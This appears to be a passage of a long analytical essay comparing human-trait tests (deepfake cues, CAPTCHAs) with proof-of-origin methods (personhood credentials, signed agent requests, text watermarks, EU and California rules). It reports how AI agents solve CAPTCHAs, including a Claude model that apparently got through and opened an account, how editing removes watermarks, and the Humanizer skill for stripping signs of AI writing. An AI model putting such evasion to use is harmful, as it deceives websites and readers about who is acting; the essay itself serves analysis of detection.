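Some earlier fakes probably had a pulse too. The researchers found plausible heart rates in most of the fakes they examined from a Korean collection published in 2021, although they couldn't match these to their driver videos. Much of the work that found no heartbeat used poor-quality video, in which a pulse is hard to detect. Part of the apparent change may therefore be due to better measurement.

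### Telling the causes apart

If a trait was already spreading before anyone published it as a sign, publication can't have started the spread. Spread that begins after publication is much weaker evidence that publication caused it. Researchers published pulse-based detectors by 2020, and the Korean fakes followed in 2021. The match with the driver videos points to an accident of how face swapping works, but someone who had only the dates might have concluded that forgers had responded to the detectors.

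Comparing published traits with similar unpublished ones would help separate the effect of publication from general improvement. Suppose 10% of fakes show a trait before publication and 60% do a year later. If a similar unpublished trait rose from 10% to 50% over the same year, general improvement could account for 40 of the 50 points, leaving about 10 for publication to explain. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for blinking. Blinking spread as pictures became sharper and movement smoother, so the timing fits both explanations.

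Another clue is whether only the tested trait changed. A forger can beat a blink detector by adding only blinks, while a better model should improve many traits at once. This clue can mislead, because a by-product can also be narrow. The heartbeat in the fakes was a by-product, and it reproduced the overall pulse but not the way blood flow varies across a real face. In early experiments, a detector that used this local pattern reached an AUC of 0.87.

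Face swaps can also lose visible information. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (Murphy, Cook and Cuve, 2026) examined an older collection of fakes from Google and found that swapping disturbs the timing of facial movements. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.69, rising to 0.77 for videos with emotional expressions. Another classifier, trained on real videos to distinguish positive, neutral and negative expressions, was right 59.6% of the time on real faces and 51.1% on fakes. Swapping preserves some traits and damages others, regardless of what the forger intends.

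Deliberate imitation can be broad. When Pagan and colleagues tried to make AI-generated replies on X more humanlike, the number of topics and emotions on which those replies commonly differed from real ones fell from between 15 and 20 to 7. A broad change therefore doesn't rule out optimisation against a test, and a narrow change is only modest evidence of it.

A deliberately added trait is stronger evidence of an attempt to fool detectors when the trait has no other use. An unblinking face looks wrong to a film audience, so a toolmaker could have wanted blinks without ever hearing of the 2018 paper. Viewers can't see a pulse, so someone who deliberately added one to a fake would probably be trying to fool a detector or working on pulse measurement. The heartbeat study mentions other researchers who have built generators that include a pulse on purpose, so the presence of a heartbeat alone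 doesn't show whether someone intended it. The study's researchers could determine this because they had the driver videos and could trace the pulse to its source.

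## The case that the pressure is useful: the history of CAPTCHAs

A heartbeat that viewers can't see only helps a video pass a test, whereas the ability to read a badly printed word is useful in many other places. People who try to beat a test of that kind of ability may produce something valuable. The researchers who named CAPTCHAs wanted this to happen.

CAPTCHAs also addressed a practical problem, which was that programs were abusing websites meant for people. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT replied with a program of their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Free email companies had similar trouble with programs that opened thousands of accounts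 a minute.

### A test worth breaking

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defined a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass but current computer programs can't. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

Formally, a CAPTCHA is a test that at least a share α of people pass with a probability above β. Any program that passes with a probability above η must also be convertible into a program that solves a hard AI problem. With α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, at least 95% of people pass more than nine times in ten, and anyone whose program passes more than one time in ten can use it to solve the problem. A problem is "hard" if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write.

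Turning a program that passes a CAPTCHA into one that solves the underlying problem is trivial when the puzzle is the problem itself, as with reading a distorted word. It takes more work with MATCHA, a design in which the tester shows a picture next to a distorted one and the visitor says whether both come from the same original. To identify a distorted picture using a program that passes this test, someone can pair the picture with every original in the collection, note which pairs the program accepts, and choose one of those originals at random. If the program passes with probability η and the collection holds *N* pictures, this finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2*N*(1 − η)).

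With 1,000 pictures, the guarantee is 33% for a program that passes 99.9% of the time, but only 0.4% for one that passes 90% of the time, because even a small rate of false matches produces many wrong candidates in a collection of that size. A program can therefore do quite well on a CAPTCHA without the proof guaranteeing much about the underlying problem.

Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a win-win situation. Either nobody breaks the CAPTCHA, and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody does, and a useful AI problem is solved. They contrasted this with encryption, much of which assumes that factoring large numbers is hard. A fast way to factor is useful mainly for breaking codes, whereas a program that recognises distorted pictures and sounds could help copyright owners find altered copies of songs, or help museum curators identify paintings in photographs.

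The bargain depends on publishing the test. Von Ahn and colleagues required the CAPTCHA's code to be public and assumed that attackers know everything about it except the random choices behind each new puzzle. They also ruled out tests that rely on a secret database. In their example, a tester who owns a large secret book shows the visitor either a paragraph from it or one written by a program, and asks whether the paragraph makes sense. This test might well separate people from machines, but an attacker who got the book could pass without improving AI.

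They didn't expect any CAPTCHA to last forever. They argued that, from a mechanistic point of view, the human brain is a program that passes the test, so nobody can prove that no other program can. Many AI researchers already believed that machines would eventually solve every hard AI problem. A CAPTCHA can still be useful because it has to work only when someone takes it. If it protects an online poll, a program written after the poll closes can't affect the result. Encryption may have to work for much longer, because some messages must stay secret for decades.

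### How repetition widens a small gap

A puzzle can be useful even if machines sometimes solve it. If machines solve a puzzle 10% of the time, requiring them to solve two fresh puzzles in a row cuts their pass rate to 1%. But if people solve each puzzle 95% of the time, this also lowers their pass rate, to about 90%. Setting more puzzles and allowing a few mistakes works better. If the test requires three correct answers out of five, 99.9% of people pass and only 0.9% of machines do.

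Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that repetition can widen any gap, however small. If people solve each puzzle with probability β and machines with probability η, the number of puzzles needed to bring both kinds of error down to ε is of the order of

ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

Suppose people solve 95% of the puzzles and machines solve 90%, and the tester will accept a 1% error rate in each direction. The gap is 0.05, its square is 0.0025, and ln(100) is about 4.6, so the formula gives roughly 1,800 puzzles. That is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. An exact calculation gives about 600, with a pass mark near 93%, and at ten seconds a puzzle the test would take 100 minutes. Requiring 44 correct answers in a row would be quicker, but it would stop about 90% of the people along with 99% of the machines.

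The number of puzzles needed to tell people from machines is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their success rates, so halving the gap quadruples the number. A CAPTCHA therefore becomes impractical well before machines catch up with people, even though enough puzzles could still separate them in theory. If machines overtake people, no pass mark will let people through and keep machines out.

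The calculation also has to use the best program's success rate. Suppose machines pass 10% of the time on average because one program in ten always passes. That program will get through any number of rounds, and its owner can use it as often as they like.

### From distorted words to browser agents

Yahoo!'s early CAPTCHA asked visitors to type a distorted word. By the time the 2003 paper came out, the computer scientists Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed it about 80% of the time. This encouraged von Ahn and colleagues because Mori and Malik had taken up the puzzle as a challenge and considered their method a significant advance in reading text generally.

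Websites kept using distorted text for many years. In 2013 the company Vicarious announced a program that could read it with up to 90% accuracy, and von Ahn said he saw such claims every few months. In 2018 researchers published an attack that worked on all 11 text schemes then used by the 50 most popular websites.

Meanwhile, designers had turned to tests that asked visitors to recognise objects. Microsoft's Asirra, available in a test version by 2008, asked them to tell cats from dogs in photographs, which people did correctly 99.6% of the time. Microsoft closed it in 2014. Other services showed grids of photographs. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline of these image puzzles to large general-purpose vision models. Companies such as Arkose Labs then introduced small logic games, in which a visitor might rotate an object or match icons.

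AI agents can now play many of these games. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 always solved a puzzle that involves picking out an animal. On a puzzle called Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row, leading models succeeded in 80–90% of attempts. The researchers think agents find older puzzles easy because these puzzles break down into short steps that an agent can check one at a time.

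CAPTCHAs now also serve as training data for AI agents. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50,000 puzzles created for this purpose. Its results for models without this training suggest that the older puzzles aren't completely obsolete. On 4,000 puzzles of 20 familiar types, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of three commercial models, solved 69% and people solved 94%, though only two people were tested. On the Bingo puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 20% and Gemini solved 93.5%.

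These agents received only screenshots and had to click on the right pixels, while the agents in the tests by Liu and colleagues also received a list of the page's interactive elements. This may explain some of the difference in scores. A puzzle that stops 31% of attempts gives a website little protection if visitors can try again, because at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

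### The new puzzles of 2026

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published 27 families of puzzles designed around things that agents do badly. In some, only movement reveals the answer. Others involve counting the holes in shapes, keeping track of a rolling die or dragging pieces into an exact position. A program can generate a practically unlimited supply of puzzles for 25 of the families, in line with the 2003 rule against relying on a secret database. The other two families use puzzles made by hand.

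The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9% of the puzzles it attempted, and the other five solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. People with a background in computer science solved 98.8%, taking 31 seconds on average. Eight people without that background solved 85.2%.

The way the researchers chose the families probably exaggerates the gap. They kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90% of a small sample. This favours families on which the model happened to do badly and the people happened to do well. But this selection effect can't account for most of the gap, because models from five other companies or product lines also failed on nearly everything.

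If every puzzle were equally hard, requiring three correct answers out of five would admit about 97% of the less technical group and 0.2% of GPT-5.2's attempts. Answering five puzzles would also take more than two and a half minutes, even at the computer scientists' speed.

Liu and colleagues also argue that attacking these puzzles would be prohibitively expensive. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run on 135 puzzles and solved about eight, or roughly $390 per success. But Gemini 3 Flash cost only $6.50 to run on all 519 puzzles and solved about 17, or roughly 40 cents per success. The cost of the most expensive model is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would have to pay.

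In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each puzzle family, written by a stronger model that had seen the puzzle's code. The overall pass rate doubled, from 3.2% to 6.4%. Almost all the improvement came from one family, in which the player clicks on red dots as they appear. The pass rate for that family rose from 15% to 100%.

Most of the puzzles stayed hard even with help based on their code, as a good CAPTCHA should, which supports part of the 2003 argument. But the model solved the red-dot puzzle without any advance in AI, which weakens another part. It already had the ability and had lacked only the right approach.

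*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of hiding the answer in movement further. It uses three-second videos of dots in which a word, an object or a walking figure becomes visible only because its dots move differently from those in the background. The viewer chooses among six answers. People were right 99.6% of the time and the best agent 20.8%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

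When the researchers removed the moving background, the best agent's score rose to 68%, so the agents could use the web page and often recognise the target once they could see it. Models that answered from a series of frames, without operating a browser, scored no higher than 20.9% on the full puzzles. The study tested only general-purpose models, but a CAPTCHA in the 2003 sense should also resist programs written specially for the task.

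Making existing puzzles harder has less effect. In tests by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 98% of puzzles of five ordinary types and 62% of harder versions of the same types. The harder versions had tighter tolerances and more ambiguous pictures, which presumably make them harder for people too.

All these models are older than the best systems of late 2026, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, describes a powerful Claude model that had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images so many times that the challenge expired. Anthropic had disclosed the case, and Capelouto (2026) also reported on it in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model eventually got through and opened an account.

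Schneier had also read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra cleared all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. The game is hard for people, and one reader replied that he couldn't get past level 4. Clearing it would show that the model can solve a wide range of puzzles, but not that it can solve them within a real website's time limit.

### What the bargain delivered

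Mori and Malik's program for the Yahoo! puzzle is the earliest and clearest example of a useful result, because it advanced research on reading text. They were academics looking for a research result, and they chose the puzzle because it was a public challenge. It therefore motivated people who had no interest in opening fake email accounts.

It is harder to credit CAPTCHAs with later progress. Companies wanted software that could read scanned documents before anyone used distorted text as a test, and AltaVista designed its early version only to defeat the reading software already on sale. CAPTCHAs gave researchers a well-defined problem and a way to measure progress, but the vision models that later beat image puzzles would probably have learned to recognise objects such as cats without them.

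The bargain also leaves out a third outcome, in which someone gets past the test and nobody learns anything. Some early CAPTCHAs used words of a fixed length or a small vocabulary, flaws that attackers could exploit without solving the general problem of reading distorted text. Other attackers paid people to solve the puzzles, for as little as $1 per thousand by 2010. Von Ahn and colleagues knew that tests without a formal proof might have specific weaknesses, and urged researchers to look for more general solutions, but spammers have no reason to do so.

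A CAPTCHA can also produce something useful while it still works. Google used reCAPTCHA to help digitise books and the archives of The New York Times by having visitors transcribe words as part of the test.

CAPTCHAs took up visitors' time, an average of 32 seconds each as estimated in 2021 by the web security company Cloudflare. They were harder for people with disabilities, and a blind visitor couldn't read a distorted picture at all. Von Ahn and colleagues recognised this problem and wanted a CAPTCHA based on understanding text, but they couldn't find a good way to make one. The program setting the test would have to produce sensible text, and programs were about as good at judging text as they were at producing it.

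The new puzzles also burden some people more than others. In the less technical group tested by Liu and colleagues, the oldest participant, a person in their eighties, solved 66.7%. At that rate, a test that requires three correct answers out of five would reject them about one time in five. The people who bear these burdens are mostly not the ones who benefit from better AI.

How long a CAPTCHA lasted depends on what counts as failure. Von Ahn's group introduced the idea in 2000, and Mori and Malik had broken the Yahoo! puzzle by 2002, yet major websites still used distorted text in 2018. A test can remain useful after an attack is published if most spammers can't run the attack or would earn too little from it. Asirra lasted about six years from its test version to its closure. Arkose Labs launched its current range of logic games in 2022, and by early 2026 general-purpose agents were solving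 comparable puzzles in research tests. One possible reason for the logic games' shorter life is that a single AI model can now attack many kinds of puzzle, whereas an attacker once needed a new program for each.

### Ability is different from likeness

A machine passes a test of ability by getting the right answer, however it does so. *CaptchaArena* includes an image-recognition puzzle that people solved only 65.5% of the time. A machine that solved it every time would always pass, although its record would be nothing like a person's. In the test of cognitive biases by Dgani and colleagues, however, a machine that makes too few mistakes stands out.

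An ability test therefore pushes machines to the human level and past it, which makes them more capable but not necessarily more like people. Sounding human also does not help a machine pass. The Claude model that Schneier describes wrote "Ugh" in its reasoning and swore at the puzzle, but failed to find the odd shape.

Puzzles that also check for plausible clicks and drags do reward imitation. In the tests by Song and colleagues, the best average score on these puzzles was 45%.

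The argument that pressure is useful therefore applies only when the test measures an ability that somebody wants for its own sake. Writing a program that adds typos to emails, for example, solves no open problem in AI. Even a well-chosen test stops distinguishing people from machines once machines have the ability. Better text recognition may help a museum or a library, but a website running a poll then needs another way to keep programs from voting.

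## The case for proving identity or origin instead

Instead of testing for things that only people can do, a website running a poll could ask each voter to prove that they are a person. It could also ask programs to identify themselves. Supporters of these approaches think that choosing better traits won't fix human-trait tests, because a program may come to produce any data that a person's behaviour produces. A valid digital signature, however, requires a particular secret number, called a private key, and a program gets no closer to guessing it by writing or clicking more like a person.

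In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue for asking people to prove that they are people. The team, which includes staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, expected AI agents to stand out at first because they browse in unusual ways, but thought they might later mimic real users convincingly. The team also found problems with other defences: subscription fees are hardest on people with low incomes, phone numbers are too easy to collect in bulk, and AI can fake a selfie with a driving licence, while a genuine one reveals far more than that someone is a person.

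Their alternative relies on two things that AI systems could not do when they wrote: pass as a person offline, and forge advanced cryptography.

### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is a real person, without showing which one. Suppose Maria wants to vote in a forum's poll. She first visits an issuer, such as a tax office. The office checks that it hasn't already given her a credential and that she is a person, for instance by seeing her face to face or examining a physical document. Her phone then stores the credential.

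When the forum asks for proof, the phone sends a pseudonym that Maria has only on that forum. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the pseudonym belongs to someone with a valid credential, without revealing anything else. If Maria tries to vote again, her phone sends the same pseudonym and the forum rejects the vote. On another website she has a different pseudonym, and neither the websites nor the tax office can connect the two, even if they share their records.

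The scheme also limits each person to one credential from each issuer. The limit matters because spammers are people and can get credentials honestly. If a forum allows one account per credential, someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts needs 10,000 credentials. If the forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can hold five, so the spammer needs credentials from only 2,000 people.

A credential doesn't show who is typing. Maria could let an AI agent vote for her, but this may not matter in a poll, since she would still have only one vote. A teacher who wants to know whether a student wrote an essay would learn almost nothing from a credential, because the teacher already knows the student is a person.

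Enrolment is itself a test of a human trait, physical presence. Presence is much harder to imitate than typing errors, and people have to prove it only occasionally rather than on every website. An issuer that enrolled people by selfie would lose this advantage.

Adler and colleagues were mostly proposing something for governments and companies to build. They considered British Columbia's Person Credential particularly relevant among existing projects. They also mentioned the European Union's planned digital identity wallets and technical standards for credentials that reveal as little as possible.

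### Agents that sign their requests

Programs that visit websites have traditionally identified themselves by sending a name in a text field, but any program can send any name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method, usually called Web Bot Auth, that replaces this name with a signature. The document is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

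The company operating an agent creates two linked keys, keeping one private and publishing the other at a standard web address. Each time the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign a short list of facts. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), an earlier draft, requires the list to include the destination, the times when the signature was made and will expire, and an identifier for the key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature against the request. A signature made for one website fails on another because the destination won't match.

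The signature doesn't have to cover the whole request. TinyFish's company newsletter lists the page path and message contents as optional. A website can therefore verify which company's agent is visiting without verifying every detail of the request. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) adds that a verified agent can still do things the website doesn't want.

Several large companies already use the method. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, and an Amazon service for running agents signs requests by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver web pages for other companies, check the signatures. Lumar still calls the method niche on the open web. Google signs only some of its automated traffic, according to NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*.

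An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator chose not to sign it, so a website that wants to block such agents still needs another test.

### Marks in text and files

Developers can also watermark their models' output by placing a statistical pattern in it that can be recognised later. A language model often has several suitable next words, and normally the model uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's models instead pick using a secret key and the few words that came before. The text looks normal to readers, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

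The statistics are easiest to follow in a simpler kind of watermark. At each step, a secret key puts half of the vocabulary on a marked list, and the model chooses words from that list more often than usual. People who don't know the key choose marked words about half the time, so a 200-word text by a person would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If a detector finds 130, that is (130 − 100) / 7.07, or about 4.2 standard deviations above chance. A person would produce at least that many marked words in only about one text in 75,000.

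The same share of marked words is much weaker evidence in a shorter text. In a 60-word text, 65% is 39 marked words, while chance would produce 30 on average. That is 2.3 standard deviations above chance, and about one in 73 human texts would have at least that many.

Anthropic's watermark has no marked list and changes only the source of the randomness, but it also needs enough text. There is little randomness to use when only one word fits, as in a sum or the title of a famous book. OpenAI's results for its own text watermark show both effects. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a false positive target of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those twice as long. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, which allows less choice of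 words.

These rates would greatly help the teacher with 900 human essays and 100 AI ones. A test with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 95 AI essays and nine human ones. Fewer than one in ten of the accused students would be innocent, compared with three in four before. The false accusations should also be spread roughly at random, because a student's style is unrelated to the secret key. But the calculation assumes that all the AI essays came from a marked model and that no one edited them.

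A watermark also provides less evidence of authorship than a teacher might want. Anthropic says its watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns press officers that using Claude to tidy or translate a release could give it an AI signature. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words in the text for the watermark to be detected.

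Images and other files can carry a record of which tool made or processed them, with a digital signature that software can check. The common standard for these signed content records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers use it too, so a photographer can show that a picture came from a camera instead of waiting for someone to look for signs of AI.

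OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company has attached records of origin to images since 2024. These records can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file, so in May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID, a Google watermark hidden in the image. It extended SynthID to audio in July.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all the company's current models worldwide. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can turn on the watermark, which is off by default.

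Few people can check text for Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermark. Anthropic gives access to its detector to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers, educational bodies and some businesses. OpenAI limits its own to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. Both companies offer public tools for checking files, but not text. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of text watermarks in 2022 and used to work at OpenAI, told Byrne (2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*) that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detection tools. Someone who receives a suspicious email still has to judge it mostly by traits such as dashes and typos.

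### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires both disclosure to people and marks that software can read. Users must know when they are interacting with an AI system, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) from the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. Deepfakes need clear labels, as does AI-generated text published on matters of public interest.

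The marking rule, Article 50(2), applies to companies that provide systems generating audio, images, video or text. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), these companies must mark the output in a machine-readable format that discloses its artificial origin. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December to comply.

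Companies that break the marking rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. The European Commission says 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's list didn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed still have a legal duty to mark output from systems they offer in the EU.

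According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the rules cover AI agents when they are meant to interact with people or generate content. An agent that only clicks through a website may do neither, so these two duties might not require it to identify itself to the website.

California has taken a narrower approach to disclosure. A 2018 state law made it illegal to mislead people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing the bot was enough to comply. The state's newer AI Transparency Act deals with marking content and took effect the same week as the EU rule. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text.

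None of these laws prohibits a machine from sounding human. A company can sell a warm, chatty AI companion as long as it makes the required disclosures.

### Where the pressure goes

If a website asks for a credential instead of testing for human traits, people who wanted to pass the test have a reason to borrow, buy or steal one. Adler and colleagues expected this, so they wanted credentials to expire or issuers to recheck holders periodically. These measures limit how long a stolen credential works, but they don't stop people from willingly lending out their own.

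Imitating human traits gets cheaper per account as the number of accounts grows, but renting credentials does not. Suppose a toolmaker spends $10,000 on a program that copies human mouse movements. That is $1 an account for 10,000 fake accounts, and ten cents for 100,000. If renting a credential costs $20, the 100,000th account costs as much as the first, and perhaps more, because every new account on a website needs another credential. That would stop a spammer who earns $5 from an account, but not a ticket tout who earns $200.

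The website can also ban a pseudonym, which stops the person behind it from returning with the same credential. This makes abuse harder, but if someone steals a credential, a ban could also shut out its owner.

Watermarks shift the incentive toward finding text without a mark. Some models don't add one, and Adler and colleagues note that users of some open models can remove the watermarking function. Editing also weakens marks. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. Anthropic says its mark will probably survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A humanizer might therefore remove a watermark even if it was designed only to change the style.

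Some people will want to remove marks even when they plan nothing illegal. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI generated it. An advertiser or writer who discloses the use of AI could therefore lose some of their audience.

The absence of a detected mark is weaker evidence of human writing when the detector misses more AI texts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 texts come from AI and a detector finds marks in 80% of them. Ignoring false positives, 760 texts remain without a detected mark, and 60 of those, or 8%, come from AI. If many users switch to unmarked models or rewrite the text, the detector might find marks in only 20% of AI texts. Then 240 of the 940 remaining texts, or 26%, come from AI, which is close to the 30% a reader could have assumed without checking.

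The users who switch are likely to be those with the most to gain from hiding. A detector may then miss most of the text from people who meant to deceive, while finding plenty of AI text from people who didn't. Readers who want to catch deception would go back to judging style, which would restore the incentive to build AI that imitates people.

Short messages are another gap. Kalina Bontcheva, one of the academics who led the drafting of the EU code, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens. Many emails, reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

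Some deception involves no AI-generated content. Adler and colleagues describe fake accounts, run by AI, that push an agenda by reposting what real people have written. A watermark detector would find nothing in those posts. Personhood credentials would help because they limit the number of accounts, regardless of what those accounts post.

### Privacy, exclusion and central control

People under oppressive governments may need to speak online anonymously. They might not trust an office that has seen their documents, even if cryptographers assure them that the office can't track what they do afterwards. Adler and colleagues accept that free expression depends on people's confidence in the system as well as its design. They also want issuers to keep as little identifying information as possible.

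Supporters of online credentials reply that the alternative may be worse, because institutions could start demanding legal identification if fake accounts overwhelm websites. In 2024 Chinese authorities proposed a national system connecting online activity with people's legal identities. This argument is strongest for services that will require some proof anyway, such as banks. It is weaker for a discussion forum that has always let people join without proof, since a convenient credential might encourage the forum to start asking for it.

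A credential can also exclude people. Someone without a tax number, the right documents or a suitable phone might lose access to services they can use today. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers that rely on different evidence, such as government documents, biometrics (measurements of the body) or the word of people who know the applicant. More issuers would let more people get a credential, but they would also let people who already have one get others. A website would have to decide how many more fake accounts it could tolerate in order to exclude fewer people. CAPTCHAs exclude people too, so the two methods should be compared by how many people each one excludes.

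Having several issuers also partly addresses the concern about central control. If the only issuer refused or withdrew someone's credential, that person could lose access to much of the internet. With several, they could apply to another, provided that websites accepted credentials from more than one issuer.

The same worry arises with signed agents. Cloudflare began using Web Bot Auth in its verified bots programme on 1 July 2025. According to Crawlbase, it also started blocking AI crawlers by default that day and opened a trial in which websites could charge them. Crawlbase argues that access is splitting into separate systems for signed and unsigned agents. It collects data from websites commercially, so it has an interest in keeping access open, but the concern is reasonable. One of the two people drafting the standard also works for Cloudflare. But the keys needed to check signatures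 are public, so any website can do so itself and decide which agents to admit. A small operator could still struggle if most websites left that decision to a few large companies.

Watermarks raise fewer privacy concerns, at least as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them. Anthropic says neither its watermark nor the key contains information about the user. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark, without revealing the user or the conversation.

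### What changes for a developer

Tests of writing style give developers a reason to make their models write more like people, because doing so helps users pass. Detection by watermark avoids this incentive, since the detector checks only whether the words match a pattern set by a key. Developers that watermark their output may still want humanlike models because customers like them.

Signing also removes a reason for companies to make their agents imitate people. If a ticket website admits signed agents, the operator doesn't need to make the cursor wobble like a human hand. But if the website blocks signed agents, or charges them more than a visit is worth, the operator again has a reason to make its agent pass as a person.

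Marking text can also drive away a developer's customers. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. A developer that acted alone would have risked losing these users to competitors that didn't mark text.

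A law that applies to every competitor reduces this risk. OpenAI began marking images two years before the EU rule took effect, but it held back its text watermark until the rule applied and still leaves it off by default outside the EU. Anthropic also introduced its text watermark to comply with the Act, and says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

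## Who has acted on published signs of AI writing

Most people who receive a suspicious text still judge it by its style, so the case against publishing a test depends partly on who changes that style once the signs of AI are public. Nobody identified a deepfake forger who had acted on the 2018 paper about blinking. The evidence is better for writing, where a named toolmaker used a public list of signs and credited it as his source.

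### From Wikipedia's list to Humanizer

In August 2025 a group of Wikipedia editors called WikiProject AI Cleanup released *Signs of AI writing*, a guide to recognising undisclosed AI text on the site. The guide, which isn't a Wikipedia policy, lists writing habits typical of chatbots and gives real examples from articles, drafts and comments. These habits include exaggerated claims of importance, a promotional tone, a lack of concrete detail, and frequent use of words such as "delve" and "pivotal".

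The editors knew that people show these signs too. In a passage that FlowingData (2025) quoted in October, they wrote that the list was "not a ban on certain words, phrases, or punctuation" and that language models had learned from human writing, including the editors' own. They also warned that some signs, particularly in punctuation and formatting, may not apply outside Wikipedia.

The list could hardly have been kept secret on a site that anyone can edit, and it was obvious at once that it could help people hide AI writing as well as spot it. On 29 August, *How to disguise your AI writing* (Smith, 2025) recommended it for both purposes.

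Siqi Chen, who publishes code under the name blader, turned the list into a tool called Humanizer less than five months after Smith's article. He created the project on 18 January 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Humanizer is a skill, a text file of instructions that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads when a task calls for it. According to its introduction, Humanizer is meant to remove signs of AI-generated writing so that a text sounds "more natural and human".

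The project shows how little work it can take to act on a published criterion. It took up 18.6 kilobytes, and Chen made his last change that day 29 minutes after creating it. He may have prepared the file beforehand, but he didn't have to train a model, and Wikipedia's editors had already worked out what makes AI prose recognisable from thousands of texts.

Chen's *Humanizer* has the model check a text for each sign, rewrite it and check it again. By version 2.5.1 the file covered 29 patterns, such as overused dashes, groups of three and vague references to experts. Chen also wants the model to add opinions, mixed feelings and a little disorder, because he thinks prose without signs of AI can still be lifeless. One entry discourages perfectly consistent hyphens because people seldom manage them. Inconsistent hyphens, like the typos in Sinceerly, are small imperfections that suggest a human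 writer.

Ten hours after Chen created the project, only one person had given it a star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The research company Nous Research now installs an adapted version by default with its Hermes Agent, and has added five patterns of its own. Because everyone who installs the agent gets the file, the number of installations doesn't show how many people use it.

### What the file cannot supply

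An instruction file doesn't change the model, and it affects the output only when an agent loads it. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes a small trial three days after Humanizer came out. The reporter had Claude write about 50 words on a subject of its choice, then ran the text through the tool. The revision was more concrete, but it kept em dashes that the tool's summary listed as replaced. GPTZero, a commercial detector, still rated the text 100% AI.

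This example shows that removing the signs readers recognise may not remove the statistical patterns that software uses. One short passage is too little to judge how well the tool works in general.

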